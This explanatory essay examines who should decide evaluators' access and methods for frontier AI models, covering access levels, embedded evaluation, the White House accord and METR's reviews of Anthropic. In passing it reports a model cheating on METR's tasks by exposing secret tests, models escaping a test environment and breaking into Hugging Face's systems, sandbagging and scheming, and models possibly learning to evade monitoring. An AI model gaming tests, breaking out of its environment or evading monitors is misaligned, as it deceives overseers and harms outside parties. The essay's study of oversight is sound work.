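# Who should allocate access levels and methods among third-party AI evaluators

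## What evaluators are given and who decides it

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation that did not build an AI model tests it or reviews its developer's safety evidence. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, and for misbehaviour such as deceiving the people who run the system. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Others are companies, and some are government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

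In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for using outside evaluators. The first is that publishing everything is no solution, because much of what matters about a model's safety is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The second is that experience in other industries gives the public good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. Much of the testing is voluntary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's use of outside testers to the launch of GPT-4, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

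A pledge of that kind still leaves someone, the allocator, to decide which organisation examines which model, how much it may see and how it uses what it sees.

### One test before a release

In June 2026 METR examined an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a version without its safeguards, both through an API, which let METR send queries to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's servers. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the text the model produces while working towards an answer), a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

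METR ran a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model repeatedly cheated. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative.

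METR did not treat any of these numbers as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. The independent test therefore depended partly on evidence from the company being tested. METR also worried that a later model might look better behaved only because it had learned to evade monitoring. Its method could not test for this, and METR wrote that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

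### Levels of access

The usual terms for these differences come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took most of them from software testing.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the model and study its outputs. This can reveal that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack, or that a certain phrasing gets round its refusals (a jailbreak). But evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of and on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, can go undetected even after a very large number of queries. Black-box testers also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

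Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of each piece of text in it, even if the model never gives that answer during testing.

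Two common forms of access are hard to place on this scale: the raw chain of thought and the "helpful-only" model. OpenAI reports that reading the chain of thought let assessors identify cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and scheming that might not show anywhere else. A helpful-only model is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so an evaluator can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is only refusing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only the model's output. They could also be called grey-box, since ordinary customers get neither. Either label is acceptable if a report on a test states exactly what the evaluator had.

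White-box access gives an evaluator full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs) and its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output). The evaluator can then train the model further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary queries didn't reveal, or search the activations for internal signs of lying. Developers have the most reason to fear giving this kind of access, since someone who holds the weights can copy the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which the evaluator can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights.

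Evaluators can also be given access to what surrounds the model, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. It includes training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Logs and conversations with staff also belong in this category. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Querying the models alone probably could not have supported that judgement. The same applies to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

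*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Such access yields evidence about how the particular system would behave, works with any system design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the title of their paper suggests, because they accept that queries are useful and argue that an audit aiming for more scrutiny needs more access. Neither position gives a rule for when the minimum is enough.

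Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate dimension from model access and information. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week, and METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Those may not have been full days of testing, since testers often share a single connection with a usage cap and reach it before they can run large tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with under three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

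### Methods, and the access each one needs

The choice of access largely fixes the choice of method. The table follows Casper and colleagues for the technical methods.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and task suites | Scores the model on set questions or tasks | Black-box |
| Manual red-teaming | Writes prompts meant to defeat the safeguards | Black-box |
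| Expert probing | Has specialists try realistic scenarios and rate the model's help | Black-box, preferably with a helpful-only model |
| Gradient-based attacks | Computes which inputs will push the model into failure | White-box, or de facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further to expose dormant abilities | White-box, or de facto white-box |
| Interpretability work | Studies the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour | White-box, or de facto white-box |
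| Document and methodology review | Checks the developer's evidence and reasoning | Outside-the-box |
| Interviews and embedded work | Questions staff and follows internal practice | Outside-the-box, including staff |

Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access when the evaluator supplies only the training examples, and as white-box access when the evaluator can also redefine what the training rewards.

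Review can be the sensible choice even where a direct test is possible in principle. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method rather than run the test, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure for it. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. But reviewers depend on what the developer chose to write down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and they described the review as relatively lightweight.

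### Seven powers in one word

"Allocating" evaluation can mean any of seven things: deciding who is qualified to evaluate, assigning an evaluator to a developer or model, setting the level of access, choosing the scope and methods, paying for the evaluation, controlling what the evaluator publishes, and settling disputes over the findings. Developers now hold most of these powers in most cases, usually under a private contract. A reform can change who holds one power without changing who holds the others, so it helps to look at how each works in practice.

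Deciding who is qualified to evaluate and choosing who does it are separate decisions, which is easy to miss when one company makes both, as Anthropic has. It has published its own criteria for evaluators, which include expertise in how evaluations go wrong and holding no equity in the company under evaluation. It has also chosen METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

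OpenAI currently sets the terms of access for its embedded evaluators, and the details of those terms matter. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November a new programme placed assessors from four outside organisations in the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx objects that staff are the people who tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

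Developers have less control over scope and methods. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, though for gpt-oss the company decided that outsiders would review rather than test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate a company's preselected approach.

Some evaluators are paid and others are not. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as money or as credit for using its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Working unpaid does not remove the developer's influence, since Anthropic could still review and edit the text of METR's summary.

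The contracts restrict what evaluators can publish. The excerpts OpenAI has released require an assessor to get written approval before publishing, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but redacted nothing. Sixteen days later, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. By then METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material. This is an improvement,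 but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

Disputes get the least attention. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, that protection came from an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the judgements about risk alone. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. Such an understanding depends on goodwill, however, and the first serious dispute would test it.

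### Splitting the powers

One body need not hold all seven. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes and divides each audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. The study does not measure which regime works better, so it shows little more than that the work can be divided.

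Dividing an evaluation among several bodies can also leave one of them with little control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, funding and model access it runs on. In a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the UK led the testing; the published record shows no case of Kenya running a model. Across the twelve African evaluation projects studied in the paper, those that controlled design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, but the same reasoning applies to any evaluator that writes its own tests and depends on a developer for model access.

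Accreditation and assignment are the two decisions most likely to be confused. Accreditation (or licensing, or designation) is an official decision that an organisation is competent to evaluate, while assignment determines which evaluator examines a particular developer. If a law licenses ten evaluators and orders every developer to hire one, the state decides who is qualified, but each developer still chooses among the ten. This leaves room for evaluator shopping, the practice of picking or replacing an evaluator according to how favourable its findings are likely to be. Unless the law provides otherwise, the developer may also keep control of access, fees and publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and, separately, standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for friendly auditors. Stein and colleagues do address assignment, suggesting a pool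 of auditors from which appointments are made according to expertise.

Four candidates could hold these powers, alone or in combination. The developer could keep choosing its evaluators and negotiating terms with each. A government institute with technical staff could run the most sensitive tests itself and decide what outside evaluators need. A regulator could require evaluations by law and license or assign the evaluators. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. An independent clearinghouse could collect fees from developers, keep a list of qualified evaluators and match evaluators with developers.

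## The case for letting developers choose

Developers pick their own evaluators today partly because nobody else has taken on the job. One argument for this arrangement is that the company that trained a model knows which of its abilities surprised the staff and which internal systems the model can reach, while an outsider has to learn all that before choosing a sensible test. President Trump made this argument bluntly in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

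Developers may not act on the risks they know about, though. Duball also relays a New York Times report that staff concerns about security at OpenAI went unheeded months before the company's models escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers also have secrets to protect, which Anthropic says include commercially sensitive details and information that could help malicious actors. A company that chooses its evaluators can vet them first and bring them on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-site evaluators can examine sensitive systems under physical controls that remote testing does not allow. The company can also supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take out of the building. These are good reasons for a developer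 to control its own premises, but weaker reasons for it to choose the evaluators, since someone else's nominee could work under the same controls.

Private agreements are quick to arrange because they don't have to wait for a statute or for a regulator to hire technical staff. Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

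Few people can do this work. METR sent one person to Anthropic in March and six in October. At OpenAI, the investigators had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A government office or a clearinghouse would have to draw on much the same people, and would first have to learn what each can do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends voluntary steps more broadly as a "race to the top". In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can raise industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible. The recent spread of embedded evaluation fits this account fairly well, although a series of incidents with uncontrolled AI agents was also pushing every company toward it.

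### What the companies promised in September

Amodei began the current round of commitments with an essay in September 2026. In the passage Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately, whatever its competitors did.

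He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent is awkward for a developer that wants to choose, because a bank does not pick its supervisors and cannot dismiss them.

Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. The chief executives of xAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, signalled general support, which Charnock and colleagues distinguish from Amodei's and Altman's commitments. OpenAI put its promise into practice only in November, with the restrictions on conversations and internal messages that its critics dislike.

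Anthropic moved first, announcing on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate and red-team its models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

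The payment terms drew the most criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while maintaining that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Credit rating agencies are similarly paid by the issuers they rate. Anthropic has in effect conceded the objection to this arrangement while asking for patience in replacing it. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture relies on the tool, and Anthropic would not want to offend so large a customer, so both companies have reasons to avoid a dispute that could make the report less frank.

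METR's terms are different. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The most detailed account of the terms is a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR can use internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

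Those terms did not govern everything METR did at Anthropic. METR had already begun assessing how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

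When METR published the result on 5 November, it disclosed that Anthropic had been entitled to redact any non-public information. This right was far wider than the redaction categories announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the engagement started early. The heavy November redactions are therefore a poor guide to how the new terms will work, and the first report written wholly under those terms will be a better one.

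### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House, extending the idea of outside review beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella supports embedding. Duball calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Anthropic calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

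Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", give an internal team responsibility for overseeing its models, bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider what the internal and external auditors report. These commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

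The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and it would be hard to call either a breach.

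The accord also sets no minimum for the auditor's access, so the developer decides which kind of audit it gets. The commitment concerns whether the company's controls work, and an auditor could try to answer that by reading policies and interviewing managers, or by running an AI agent inside the company's systems to see whether the monitors catch it. METR's March exercise at Anthropic took the second approach and found weaknesses that a review of policies could easily have missed.

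In October the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord, and the task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first deadlines, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

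Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the companies must finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check. This could let auditors comment on the standards in draft, but an auditor who helps write a standard and then audits against it has the conflict that Desai describes. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could hire a firm on 31 December, keep its promise in full, and still have no findings a year later.

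The December deadline may require nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already have outside evaluators working inside the company, but it isn't clear that all of these evaluators would count. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it hasn't exactly been "hired", and its technical investigations are not much like a conventional audit of controls. Accenture would fit the word "auditor" more easily, but it has closer commercial ties to Anthropic.

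### What METR published about Anthropic

Whether an evaluator can still criticise the developer that invited it is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of that part of the report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, on 20 October. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators.

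The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low. But they based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

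The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even modest access, to one document written by the developer itself, changed an expert judgement about a safeguard. After hearing the company's comments, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept its conclusions.

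METR had published criticism before. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

In a third case, Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public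 wording was defensible but could mislead, and METR needed the private version to point this out.

These cases are fair evidence that an invited evaluator can criticise the developer in public and be invited back. METR's February review did not stop Anthropic from giving it far deeper access in the autumn.

The evidence has gaps, however. Anthropic held a veto over the October review, and if it had used it, the public might never have learned that the review existed. Published reviews show that developers sometimes allow criticism, but not how often they block it. These reviews also come from only one evaluator and one developer, which has staked its reputation on safety. A company with less of its reputation tied to safety might tolerate less criticism.

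None of the criticism threatened a product, either. In October METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion that the risk had been low. A harder test would come if an evaluator reported, shortly before a planned launch, that the model was too dangerous to release. Nobody has yet published a case in which an embedded evaluator did this and the developer let the finding stand.

The two autumn publications also suggest that greater access makes it harder to publish. In October METR had one document and published everything it wanted to. In November it had interviews and internal data, and could share its highest-level conclusions freely but little of the evidence behind them. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Two cases do not establish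 a pattern, but it is plausible that when an evaluator sees more, more of what it sees is confidential, and the public has to rely more on the evaluator's word.

### Terms that would protect an invited evaluator

Several groups have tried to write terms that would make developer-chosen evaluation more trustworthy without taking the choice away from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for third-party evaluation, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets conditions for evaluations to meet. METR adopted it for its pilot study of AI agents inside four companies. SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce were also early adopters.

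On 18 September, the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Some signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR, and would benefit from better terms. Two signatories, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so its similar recommendations are not fully independent support for the letter.

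| Matter | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluators | Several organisations, none owned or governed by the developer or doing other significant business with it | Independent evaluators, from several organisations where the work needs it |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess comparable risks, with private conversations with employees | Equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal |
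| Publication | Methods, findings, evidence and the terms of the evaluation | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Redaction | A time-limited process, only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | A narrow right for the developer, with the evaluator stating whether redactions affect the conclusions |
| Serious findings | Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |
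| Protection | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | Legal protections agreed in advance |

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail the Forum's condition on independence, because the largest deployment of Claude Code almost certainly counts as significant business. METR's October terms come closer to meeting both sets of recommendations. Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as its own risk teams, gave up its veto and let METR comment on redactions.

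Even the strictest of these terms would not have made METR's November evidence public. Anthropic cited competition as the reason for the redactions, and the Forum's signatories accept intellectual property as a ground for redaction. Better terms could still limit what a company removes and ensure that readers learn how much the removals matter.

Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to publish a response to the report, stating which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for doing so, and then to report its progress. The assessment would run continuously so that evaluators could test whether a fix worked. It would cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment. Eventually, the most serious unresolved concerns would also go to a government body.

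Under these terms, staff have to spend time on the evaluators, and the company risks exposing embarrassing or legally damaging facts. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract templates and dedicated liaison staff to reduce the work, and agreed publication procedures to limit the legal risk. They also concede that the pilots fell well short of their recommendations. During the six days at OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved in the break-in or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

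An evaluator's weak bargaining power is harder to fix with a contract. The evaluator can ask for every term in the table, but the developer decides whether to sign and can choose a less demanding evaluator. Shared standards help a little, because a developer will have more trouble finding a less demanding evaluator if they all insist on AEF-1. That works only as long as the evaluators a developer might want keep to the standard, and a large consulting firm with other business to protect has less reason to do so than a nonprofit.

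### Objections and replies

Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

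The objection about social ties has some merit, but METR's published criticism suggests that those ties don't keep it quiet. They might still soften its judgement in ways outsiders can't see. The field is also small enough that people with the expertise to evaluate a frontier developer have often met the people who work there. Anthropic's use of several evaluators reduces its reliance on METR, though with Accenture it replaces social ties with commercial ones. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic announced METR's terms a month after the essay appeared, and they rule out a veto, but an evaluator that depends on an invitation can still lose it.

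Access without skill would not achieve much. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

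Two of the accord's critics sell the kind of service they want it to require. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and says so in the article. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a related case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Anyone can confirm Desai's main objection, that the accord doesn't define an auditor, but the commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the remedy. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would suit established assurance firms and could shut out a group like METR, whose skill lies in studying AI models. Desai partly allows for this, writing that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals and that neither background qualifies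 a person to assess everything.

Critics who do not sell audits have also attacked the premise of self-policing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much unless the companies' intentions match the public interest, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. On that view, better terms for evaluators do not address the main problem, because a company will still have a commercial reason to press on after an evaluator reports a danger.

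Defenders of the accord mostly answer that it is a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would do more in time. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thinks the accord balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, and counts safety work as part of that innovation. The December deadlines give this reply some support, since they added dates within ten weeks to a promise that had none. However, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Meanwhile, Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

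The published deadlines also don't cover disputes between a company and its auditor. A company that hires an auditor in December and dislikes the draft findings in March could replace the auditor without missing a deadline. The deadlines don't require the company to tell the public or the next auditor why the first one left.

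## The case for government institutes

A public body that tests models itself gets its income from taxpayers rather than the developer, so it loses no fee by reporting a harsh finding, and the developer cannot replace it with a gentler evaluator. Its staff can also hold security clearances. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator should test it on the steps where real weapons programmes get stuck. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, so private evaluators and developers mostly have to guess what those steps are.

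The same knowledge helps in deciding how much access a test needs. An official who knows how a particular attack works can judge whether API queries would be enough or whether someone has to retrain the model without its safeguards. The official often could not explain the request to a developer's uncleared staff, so a developer that controls access will sometimes refuse a request without knowing what it was for. This is a good reason to let a government institute decide what it and its contractors need to see, rather than have it test whatever a company sends.

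Governments already have a similar mandate for other products. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives the example of cars. The US road safety agency crashes them into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

### What other high-risk industries do

Stein and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing industries. Their nine cases cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They rated each case on "criticality", which combines how uncertain the risks are, how much harm could fall on outsiders, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. The measures were rough. For sensitivity, for example,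 they used the secrecy classification that governments give the relevant documents.

Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where failures could do serious harm and in those dominated by a few firms. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with plant staff.

The study derives a three-step procedure from these cases. Policymakers first ask how critical an audit is, and give critical audits to a public body or an auditor it appoints. They then ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently. This step favours private firms when there are many audits that need little sensitive information. Finally, they match each type of audit to a suitable auditor.

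Applied to AI, this procedure splits the work by access level. A private market under public oversight could handle black-box tests, which need less sensitive information, and audits of governance and security, which other industries have long experience of conducting. Public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. Because there are few frontier developers, the number of such tests might stay low enough for a public body that cannot expand quickly. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials could work in a joint team with publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer.

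Incentives also explain why it matters who chooses the auditor. An auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the company to choose it again. An auditor appointed by the government also wants reappointment, but has to earn it through the quality of its work, because public scrutiny keeps public bodies honest.

Stein and colleagues did not measure results in their comparison, so they have to assume that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions. They acknowledge that politics and history also shaped who does the auditing. In 2024 they also called the criticality of advanced AI unclear. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is a reason to rate the potential harm to outsiders higher. But their first step can be met by publicly appointed auditors as well as public bodies, so the study is a better argument against letting developers choose than for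 having officials run the tests.

### How the two institutes get access

The British government set up its institute in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, but gave it no statutory right to examine models. The institute has relied on agreements with developers.

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order changes only the name, not the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and news reports were using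 that name by mid-October.

Its access also rests on voluntary agreements. The centre announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing would be done in classified environments. The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that the centre can also receive models with reduced safeguards and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

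This access is better than an ordinary customer's, but hard to compare with METR's employee-like access at Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

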